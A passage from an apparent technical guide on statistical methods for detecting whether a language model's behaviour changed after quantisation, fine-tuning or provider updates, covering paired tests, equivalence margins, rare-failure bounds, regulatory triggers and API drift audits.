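- The max-drop test calculates (losses − gains)/√(losses + gains) for each benchmark and keeps the largest value. It then simulates fair coins for all the benchmarks to find how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large. It is the most sensitive when only one benchmark gets worse.
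- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up −2 ln *p*. With *T* benchmarks, it compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom. It is a compromise between the other two.

| Version of the 8B model | Pooled p-value | Max-drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 copy | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8-bit weights only | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

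The methods disagree about the copy with 8-bit weights because of one benchmark of difficult science questions, on which it had 17 losses and 4 gains. Those 21 flips barely affect the pooled test, which includes 1,126 flips in total. The loss could be real, but it could also be chance, since this copy was one of ten versions of the 8B model that the researchers tested.

The procedure flags a version if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory, this rule could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, but the rate was lower in simulations because the three tests tend to agree. An evaluator who has reason to expect one kind of damage should choose the matching test beforehand.

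### Why the number of flips proves little

Harmless changes also cause flips. The rerun and the changes of engine and hardware described earlier each flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of items. Losses and gains were roughly balanced, with 163 losses and 168 gains in the rerun and 327 losses and 363 gains on the other type of GPU.

Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for the number of flips. If two versions are equally accurate, half the flips should be losses, but theory can't predict the total because it depends on the software and the test. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips occurred on the mathematics benchmark, so the same model had only three across the other five benchmarks.

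A fixed limit on flips gives misleading results. A limit of 5%, taken from the discussion by Dutta and colleagues, would reject the FP8 copy that lost no accuracy but accept an 8-bit copy of the 70B model that flipped 4.2% of the items and lost 0.61 points of accuracy (p = 0.00001). The 8-bit cache on the 70B model caused about as many flips as that 8-bit copy (848 against 847) but less than half the loss.

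The argument rules out a null derived from theory, but an evaluator can still measure one by counting the flips that several harmless versions cause, then compare the change with those counts. This is worth doing because McNemar's test, the coin-toss test, can't detect a change whose losses and gains balance. Hua and colleagues found balanced changes of this kind in bias, and they may matter to the people affected.

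### Testing against several harmless versions

A paired test becomes too sensitive for judging harmlessness once the test set is large. Suppose the true accuracy of acceptable 8-bit or retrained copies differs from the original's by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The evaluator measures each difference with a standard error of *s*. The differences between the harmless copies and the original then have

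total variance = *σ*² + *s*².

Adding items reduces *s* but not *σ*. In the table, the harmless copies have a *σ* of 1 point and an average difference of zero, and each flips 8% of the items. The last column gives the share of these copies that would differ significantly from the original in a two-sided paired test at the 5% level.

| Items | *s* | √(*σ*² + *s*²) | Harmless copies found "different" |
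|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.26 points | 1.61 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 29% |
| 8,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 55% |
| 32,000 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 76% |

With 32,000 items, an evaluator who allowed only for measurement noise would question any difference above 0.3 points. Allowing for harmless variation as well raises the threshold to about 2 points.

Drug safety researchers have the same problem, because a very large set of health records can make a small bias look like a significant side effect. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, studied records from the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign. They compared how often illnesses occurred after vaccination with how often they had occurred a year earlier. They did this for 93 conditions that the vaccine doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so any apparent effect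 had to come from chance or bias. From these results they estimated the average bias *μ* and its standard deviation *σ*. They then judged a new estimate *x* by

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + *s*²).

Before this correction, 18.3% of the harmless conditions appeared to be side effects, even though the researchers had already allowed for looking at the data every month. After it, 5.4% did, close to the intended 5%. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a 2026 study of medical records, similarly reports that ten of its 22 control conditions were significant before correction and none were afterwards.

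For a language model, *x* is the measured shift from the change being judged, and the harmless versions provide *μ* and *σ*. If the evaluator ran the same test on the harmless versions and the changed one, the spread of the harmless shifts already includes measurement noise, so the evaluator should not add it again. If the harmless versions had a test of a different size, the evaluator subtracts the noise variance of that test and adds the noise variance of the test used on the changed version.

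As with reruns, estimating *μ* and *σ* from a few versions raises the threshold. Suppose six harmless fine-tunes lower a model's refusal rate by an average of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a suspect fine-tune lowers it by 6 points. The suspect fine-tune is (6 − 2)/1.5 = 2.7 standard deviations from the harmless average. If the evaluator knew *μ* and *σ* exactly, the one-sided threshold at the 5% level would be 1.645 standard deviations. With estimates from six versions, it is 2.015 × √(1 + 1/6), or 2.2. The suspect fine-tune still exceeds this threshold, but it would not exceed the threshold of 3.4 that applies with only three harmless versions. The decision to release the model still depends on the full 6-point drop.

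*σ* can be much larger than *s*. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs that differed only by seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual margin of error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, or a standard error of about 1.7. Even an infinitely long test would therefore reduce the standard deviation only from 4.4 to about 4.0 points. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either.

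Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether gender swaps moved a model's answer probabilities further, on average, than rewordings did. Each question had its own rewording, so adding questions also added harmless edits. When comparing models, however, an evaluator who tests one 8-bit copy on 10,000 questions still has only one harmless version.

The formula also assumes that a harmless change of the kind under test would produce shifts like those of the chosen harmless versions. Schuemie and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their field "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. This assumption is easier to defend when the harmless versions closely match the change under test, as the matching rule requires.

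### Ranking the change among harmless versions

The formula also assumes that harmless shifts follow a bell curve, which three scores of 76, 69 and 76 do little to support. Ranking avoids this assumption. The evaluator lines up the changed version with *k* harmless versions and counts how many of the harmless shifts are at least as large in the direction of concern. The p-value is

(1 + that number)/(*k* + 1).

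*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to detect unusual data of any kind. If the changed version is just another harmless one, it is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance that it comes last among 20 versions is 1 in 20.

With *k* harmless versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*k* + 1), however extreme the change. With five versions, the minimum is about 17%. An evaluator needs 19 to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. Producing that many is realistic for reruns and perhaps for quantised copies, but rarely for retrained models. With fewer versions, the evaluator has to rely on the bell curve or report only that the change was larger than all the harmless shifts.

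Comparing every run of an unchanged model with every other run can understate the p-value, because the differences aren't independent. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusually low score can make all nine differences large. If a change is larger than all 45 differences, treating them as independent gives a p-value of 1/46, or 2.2%. But the largest difference is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the difference between two more runs of the unchanged model will exceed that gap about 5.5% of the time. To get 19 independent differences, the evaluator needs 38 runs, each used only once. Ranking the scores themselves takes less computing, since 19 runs of the reference model and one of the changed version are enough for a p-value of 5%.

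The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible sets of harmless versions, so the rate for a particular set can be higher or lower. Suppose an evaluator collects 19 harmless versions once and flags every later release that is more extreme than all of them. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that none of the 19 comes from the most extreme tenth of harmless versions. In that case, more than 10% of harmless releases will cause false alarms for as long as the evaluator keeps using the set. Bates and colleagues give a stricter method that guards against unlucky sets but is less likely to detect real changes. Adding new harmless versions over time also helps.

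When releases share a reference set, their p-values are not independent, because if the set's versions happen to be unusually similar, every release will look unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's method then gives too many false alarms. With three times as many tests as reference points, the false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of 5% as both numbers grow. Kübler and colleagues can use Fisher's method because their six benchmarks contain different items.

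### Finding the items that changed

An evaluator may also want to know which answers changed. The reliable change index comes from clinical psychology, where Jacobson and Truax introduced it in 1991 to judge whether a patient had changed by more than the measurement error of a test. Cacioli applied it to benchmark items. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of ten sampled answers that the old and new versions got right on an item, the index is

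(*p₂* − *p₁*)/*S*, where *S* = √(*SEM₁*² + *SEM₂*²).

Each version's measurement error is *SEM* = *SD* × √(1 − *r*), where *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores across all items and *r* is their reliability. To estimate *r*, Cacioli split the ten answers into two random halves many times, correlated the halves across items and corrected the correlations for the halves' shorter length. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

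| | Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) to 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 items | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| *S* | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Items reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Items reliably worse | 270 | 254 |
| Median size of a reliable change | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Behind each small rise in accuracy, hundreds of items improved and nearly as many got worse. Llama lost ground in physics and Qwen in law, although both gained overall. (Elsewhere the paper gives 426 changed items for Llama instead of 591, and the median of 0.50 refers to those 426.)

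The index probably counts too many changes, because it uses the same *S* for every item. For Llama, 1.96 × 0.085 is 0.167, so a difference of two answers in ten counts as a change. That threshold is reasonable for items the model nearly always gets right or wrong. But if an unchanged model has an even chance of answering an item correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% for such an item would require a threshold of five answers. Many of the reported changes are larger than that, especially for Qwen, whose median change was 0.90, a shift from nearly always wrong to nearly always right or the reverse.

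Cacioli checked the totals by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Llama, only 5% of shuffles produced a total of 229 or more, and both actual totals were well above that limit. For Qwen, the limit was 299, so the 306 improvements barely exceeded it and the 254 deteriorations fell below it. Shuffling mixes answers from two different models, so the test does not show how many "reliable" changes an unchanged model would produce. An evaluator can measure that by collecting a second set of ten answers from the reference model and calculating the index between the two sets.

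### Testing many behaviours at once

Even a perfectly calibrated test at the 5% level would report about 100 changes among 2,000 items when nothing had changed. The same happens on a smaller scale when an evaluator measures deception, flattery, refusals and a dozen other behaviours. There are three common corrections for *m* tests:

- Bonferroni's method accepts only p-values below 0.05/*m*. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.
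- Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/*m*. It accepts that one and all the smaller ones.

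Suppose six behaviours have p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, five of them are significant at the 0.05 level. One remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and four after Benjamini–Hochberg. Hua and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg on their comparisons of bias scores, which reduced the share of significant changes from 17.8% to 11.4%.

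Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that applying Bonferroni's method to 40 comparisons raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and that an evaluator then needs 2.1 times as many items to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference. When missing a loss of safety would be worse than a false alarm, it may be better to use new items to retest every result with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. If the release decision depends on one behaviour, naming that behaviour in advance removes the need for correction.

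Bonferroni's method works badly with ranking because testing ten behaviours requires a p-value of 0.005, which would take 199 harmless versions. An evaluator can avoid this by adapting the idea behind the max-drop test. With 19 harmless versions and the changed one, the evaluator calculates each behaviour's mean and standard deviation across all 20 and expresses each version's shift from the mean in standard deviations. The evaluator then keeps only the largest harmful shift for each version and ranks the 20 results. If the changed version has the largest shift, the p-value is 0.05 however many behaviours were measured, though each added behaviour gives the harmless versions another chance to produce a large shift.

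## Deciding how large a change matters, and showing that none that large occurred

A change that passes every test in the previous section may still have done damage, because small tests miss most small losses. Suppose a fine-tune lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points and switches 10% of the items between right and wrong. With 200 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would miss the loss about 85% of the time. Finding no significant difference on so few items would therefore be weak evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

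A claim that nothing important changed therefore needs an equivalence margin, but developers rarely set one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had a margin stated in advance. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a figure taken from the test results.

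Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, using a margin of 2 points. For older compressed models made by volunteers, 5% of the comparisons showed equivalence and 27% showed a significant difference. For newer ones from one company, 17% showed equivalence and 6% showed a significant difference. Most comparisons in each group (69% and 78%) were too small to show either. The totals imply that 11 comparisons showed both, which is possible because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin.

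### Two one-sided tests

The standard method for showing equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin *m*, and asks whether the data rule that out. With a measured difference *d* and a standard error *s*, the evaluator calculates

(*d* + *m*)/*s* and (*m* − *d*)/*s*.

If the first is above 1.645, the data rule out a true difference of −*m* or lower, and if the second is, they rule out +*m* or higher. Equivalence requires both, which means the 90% interval, *d* ± 1.645*s*, must lie entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so only one of the two tests can pass wrongly, and a 90% interval is therefore enough for a 5% error rate.

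Often only a loss matters. The evaluator can then run a single non-inferiority test, which requires the largest plausible loss to be smaller than the margin and ignores any gain.

The table applies these rules to accuracy losses that Kübler and colleagues measured on Llama models. The three margins are only illustrations, since a real margin must be chosen before the results are known.

| Version | Loss ± standard error (points) | 90% interval | Margin 0.3 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1 |
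|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rerun | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.10 | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| 8B, FP8 copy | −0.04 ± 0.19 | −0.35 to 0.27 | inconclusive | equivalent | equivalent |
| 70B, FP8 copy | 0.20 ± 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.41 | inconclusive | equivalent | equivalent |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.52 | inconclusive | inconclusive | equivalent |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.48 to 1.10 | too large | inconclusive | inconclusive |

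The 70B model with an 8-bit cache is worse than the original, because its interval excludes zero, but it is still equivalent to the original within 1 point. The FP8 copy of the 8B model scored slightly better than the original but fails the equivalence test at 0.3 points, because it could be as much as 0.35 points better. It passes a non-inferiority test at the same margin, because it is unlikely to be more than 0.27 points worse.

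Other studies have also found versions that differed detectably but were still equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model for adjusting sound with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, excludes zero but lies inside the margin of 0.25. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, gave 12 models the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. On the puzzles they could match item by item, four models differed significantly between the languages before correction for multiple tests, but by no more than 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. That margin matches the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, so the result means that language matters less than a step in difficulty, though a 4.8-point loss could still matter to Korean users.

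Evaluators can also leave the choice of margin to the reader. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials and reported the tightest margin the data would support, instead of a verdict at one margin. This tightest margin is the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For the 70B model it would be 0.41 points for the FP8 copy and 0.52 for the 8-bit cache, which readers could compare with their own margins. Zhang and Yang call such figures exclusion bounds. They show how large a change the data rule out, but somebody still has to decide whether a smaller one would matter.

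Showing equivalence on one measure doesn't establish equivalence on another. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, tested whether models that control robots still work if they compute each action in one step instead of the usual 4 to 10. With a margin of 3 points, 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation showed equivalence, 6 showed a difference and 7 were inconclusive. On a separate task with 24 valid routes around obstacles, one model succeeded about equally often with either method (87.0% and 88.5%), but the number of successful routes it used fell from 19 to 8. An evaluator who cares about the variety of routes needs a separate margin for it.

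### How small a change a test can detect

The minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection. A result has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them will exceed that threshold if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors above it. For a paired test of *N* items with a flip rate *f*, the minimum detectable change is therefore about

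2.8 × √(*f*/*N*).

Halving the smallest change an evaluator can detect takes four times as many items. If 10% of the answers flip, an evaluator needs about 490 items to detect a change of 4 points, 1,960 for 2 points, 7,840 for 1 point and 31,400 for half a point.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose calculating the minimum detectable change before the test. Their pilot study shows why. They compared four models with 4-bit copies on four benchmarks, using 500 questions each, and the largest difference was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable change was 4.0 points if 10% of the answers had flipped, but 2.8 if only 5% had. They had not kept the results for individual questions, so they couldn't tell which applied.

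They suggest that evaluators write down five things in advance:

- which difference they will estimate, and from how many items;
- the significance level and the desired chance of detection;
- the highest flip rate they expect, with a reason;
- the minimum detectable change that follows;
- a commitment to keep the result for every item, and to recalculate if the flip rate turns out higher.

If a measured difference is below the minimum detectable change, Zhuang and colleagues advise calling it indistinguishable at that sample size instead of "small".

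Showing equivalence takes a similar number of items. Singh's formula is (2.49 × √*f*/*m*)², where *f* is the share of answers that flip, *m* is the margin, and 2.49 is 1.645 + 0.84. On MMLU, compressed copies typically flip 14% of the answers, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. But the formula gives an 80% chance of success only for a non-inferiority test. Equivalence requires passing both one-sided tests, and with that many questions two equally accurate versions would pass both only 60% of the time. Restoring the 80% chance means replacing 2.49 with 2.93, which raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions. If the new version is truly 1 point worse, the evaluator needs about 8,700, because only 1 point separates it from the margin.

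A test of hard questions can need fewer items than an easier one. By Singh's formula, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs about a third as many items as MMLU, because compressed copies of a model typically flip only 4.8% of GPQA answers.

For fine-tunes, the number of training runs can limit how small a difference you can rule out. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a selective form of fine-tuning with the full form, using eight training seeds for each. On one task the two differed by only 0.30 points, but results varied so much between seeds that the interval for the difference ran from −2.04 to +2.64. The comparison therefore showed equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

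### Where the margin comes from

A small change in the margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a model's sub-networks. It found 5 of 10 pairs of designs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the measure of prediction error, and all 10 equivalent with a margin of 0.03. The evaluator therefore needs to justify the choice of margin, which can be based on the range of harmless variation, the harm that a change would cause, or convention.

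**The benign range.** If people already accept 8-bit copies of a model that move a score by up to 1 point, a fine-tune that moves it by less seems to need no further defence. This works even for behaviours whose harm nobody can quantify. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says a known noise floor is easier to defend than a round number. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) similarly sets its margin at twice a tolerance measured from the data.

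But the range can be too wide, for example if it included the fine-tune on correct medical advice that reduced Llama's refusals by 19 points. Poor measurement also widens the range, so a careless evaluator gets a wider margin than a careful one unless both first subtract the measurement noise. Margins based on disagreement between human raters can also be too wide. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100, partly because raters typically disagree by more than that. But raters' disagreements about single texts largely average out over many texts, so a consistent drop of 3 points could still be a real loss of quality.

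An operator can set the margin by the harm a change would cause. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, and its operator decides that 500 more harmful answers a month would be intolerable. The margin for the refusal rate is then 0.5 percentage points. If an update flips 4% of the answers, a non-inferiority test needs about 9,900 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of passing an update that does no harm.

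With this method, critics can dispute the 500 directly, and a noisier test doesn't widen the margin. But the method requires data on how people use the model and a judgement about how bad each failure is, and the resulting test may cost too much. An operator who can afford only 1,000 prompts will usually get an inconclusive result. The operator can then argue openly for a wider margin or hold back the update, but can't claim to have shown that the update is safe.

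Some researchers compare the margin with another difference that matters to users. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed models solve as many programming tasks as larger files, and uses a margin of 3 points because moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model gained at least 5.2. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows 5 points between the models in its top group because the next group was 30 to 48 points away, and repeats the test at 3 and 7 points. These comparisons help someone choose a model, but they do not show that a loss of 3 or 5 points is harmless in itself.

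A customary margin, such as 2 points of accuracy, makes studies comparable and leaves less room for choosing a margin that suits the result. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for steering models' use of tools, added a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were in, but labels that analysis exploratory. Singh's audit at one stage treated each developer's largest reported loss as that developer's margin, which raised the number of claims resting on too small a test from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because the losses were results, and nobody had set them as limits. A margin fixed beforehand, like Kaplan's 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, can't be adjusted to suit the results.

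However, margins set by convention aren't adjusted for how common the behaviour is, so they can be dangerously large when it is rare. Kübler and colleagues call the 2% limit for accuracy arbitrary. A rise of 2 points would take a misalignment rate from 0.4% to 2.4%, which is six times as high. Margins based on a fraction of the standard deviation have the same problem. At a rate of 0.4%, individual replies have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would allow the rate to quadruple.

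Harm is the best basis for setting the limit on change in any behaviour that can hurt people. The benign range is still useful there because it shows whether ordinary updates can meet that limit. For general tests of ability, where a small loss rarely endangers anyone, a limit set by convention is good enough.

### Rare and severe behaviour

A margin on an average gives almost no protection against a failure that is rare but disastrous. If a behaviour occurs at a true rate *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

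*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model fails none of 300 trials, its failure rate could still be up to 1%, and after 3,000 trials without a failure it could still be up to 0.1%. Two versions that both score zero may still differ. In Sujit and colleagues' tests on a real robot, one model failed all 100 attempts at a task with both methods, and the 90% interval for the difference still ran from −2.6 to +2.6 points.

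Suppose a developer tests an assistant with 3,000 independent prompts before and after a fine-tune, and neither version gives instructions for making a weapon. If the assistant answers a million similar requests a day, this result is compatible with up to 1,000 such replies a day from the new version. Even if the true rate had risen from one in a million to one in 10,000, or from 1 reply a day to 100, the new version would have had a 74% chance of giving none in the test. An equivalence test with a 1-percentage-point margin would easily pass this hundredfold increase. To lower the limit to 10 replies a day, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

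A single failure raises the limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A judge that misses failures raises it too. If the judge misses 23% of harmful replies, as Kaplan's medical classifier did, the limit is 3.9/*n* even when it detects none. As in other tests, repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent trials.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, while an attacker will look for requests that make the model fail. Evaluators can learn more from the same number of trials by using prompts designed to provoke the failure. If the reference model fails on 5% of these prompts, an ordinary paired test can detect a sizeable increase, though only for prompts of that kind. Someone should also read every reply that the judge flags, because one confirmed set of weapon instructions deserves investigation even if the overall rate is well within the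 margin.

### When rules require a new evaluation

European law uses training compute to decide when another company's modification of a model counts as a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission then assumes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that can't estimate the original compute uses a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer's later training, including fine-tuning, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

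Regulators can check compute without testing the model, but compute is a poor guide to behaviour, as the ten-example fine-tune of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have also seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with fairly small sets of training data. Quantisation involves little or no training, so it would rarely reach the threshold. The rule determines who has legal duties, and a modified model that stays below the threshold may still need testing.

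The EU's Code of Practice uses a criterion based on effects instead. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, calls for companies to update a model's risk report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training that changes what the model can do. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" get lighter treatment. To say that a model qualifies is to make a non-inferiority claim, which a company could support with a stated margin and an interval.

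Company frameworks tend to set thresholds for what a model can do, regardless of what the previous version could do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, centres on risk reports, in which the company explains why it continues to develop and deploy its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One of the policy's thresholds, whose definition Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI research. A new model version could cross such a threshold with a small improvement, or change a great deal without reaching it. The 2024 version of the policy also had triggers based on change, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

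The US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to asking for a margin in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new application.

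A language model developer could write a similar plan for routine updates. It might allow conversion to a named 8-bit format if the refusal rate on 10,000 specified prompts is non-inferior within a margin of 0.5 percentage points and a reviewer finds no severe failure among the flagged replies. An update that failed either condition, or that the plan didn't describe, would go through the full evaluation.

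## Detecting unannounced changes in a model served over the internet

A developer that follows such a plan knows when its model changes, but people who use the model over the internet often don't. They send requests through an API, the provider's interface for other people's programs, and get text back. They can't inspect the weights, choose the hardware or control the server load, and the provider may compress, retrain or replace the model under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited nine providers and found that only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers.

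The provider can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Unless a model's weights are public, outside evaluators cannot put new questions to a version once the provider has replaced it, so they usually have only its old answers to compare against.

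### An early comparison of two ChatGPT versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while OpenAI still offered both. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. When the researchers ran each version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was far larger than the variation between runs of the same version. That variation more than doubled from March to June, which is a good reason to measure it for both versions.

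The study's best-known result was weaker. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first version, GPT-4 correctly identified prime numbers 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions were mostly guessing, so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in their usual guess rather than a loss of ability.

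Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This drop may not reflect a lost ability, because many of the added numbers had small factors and were easy to recognise as composite. The critics had left such numbers out. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range Chen and colleagues used end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only those as composite, and called everything else prime, would also have scored about 84%.

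The programming results have a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can break software built on the model even when the model is as capable as before.

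### Comparing samples of answers

Model Equality Testing checks whether an API gives the same distribution of answers as a reference. The null hypothesis is that, for each prompt in a chosen set, every possible answer is equally likely to come from either source. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, a temperature of 1 and ten answers per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long. The test has four steps:

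1. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
2. Average these counts over pairs from the reference, over pairs from the API, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions.
4. Get a p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the source labels.

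If reference pairs match at 12 positions on average, API pairs at 14 and mixed pairs at 10, the distance before any rescaling is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the two distributions are the same, the expected distance is zero.

At the 5% significance level, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. After a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

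Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They accepted both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both at the 1% level. An endpoint that really serves one of the two will fail that comparison at most 1% of the time, so accepting two versions doesn't add false alarms. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

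A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Distance explained only 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in programming accuracy.

### Cheaper alarms from a single token

Repeating such a test every hour is expensive, so later methods use much less text. The table compares four of them. The first three costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for its GPT-4.1 model.

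| Method | What it reads | Null hypothesis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | Both sources have the same distribution of answers | $146 a year |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | The probabilities come from the same distribution | $0.14 a year |
| B3IT | The first token only | The model's weights have not changed | $2.20 a year |
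| Stability Monitor | Answers of a few tokens | Both sets of answers have the same distribution | 800 requests per check |

**Log-probability tracking.** Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" several times, request one token each time, and average each candidate token's log probability. They repeat this later, compute the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and use a permutation test to check whether it is larger than chance would explain. They need a statistical test because the batch effects described earlier make the values vary between requests, so a check for exact equality would report changes even when the model was the same.

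TinyChange measures sensitivity using 58 altered versions of a model, with changes made in graded steps. These include fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, deleting between a thousandth and all of the weights, and adding random noise. Applying the changes to five models gave 290 variants. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger reading than comparing the original with itself (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

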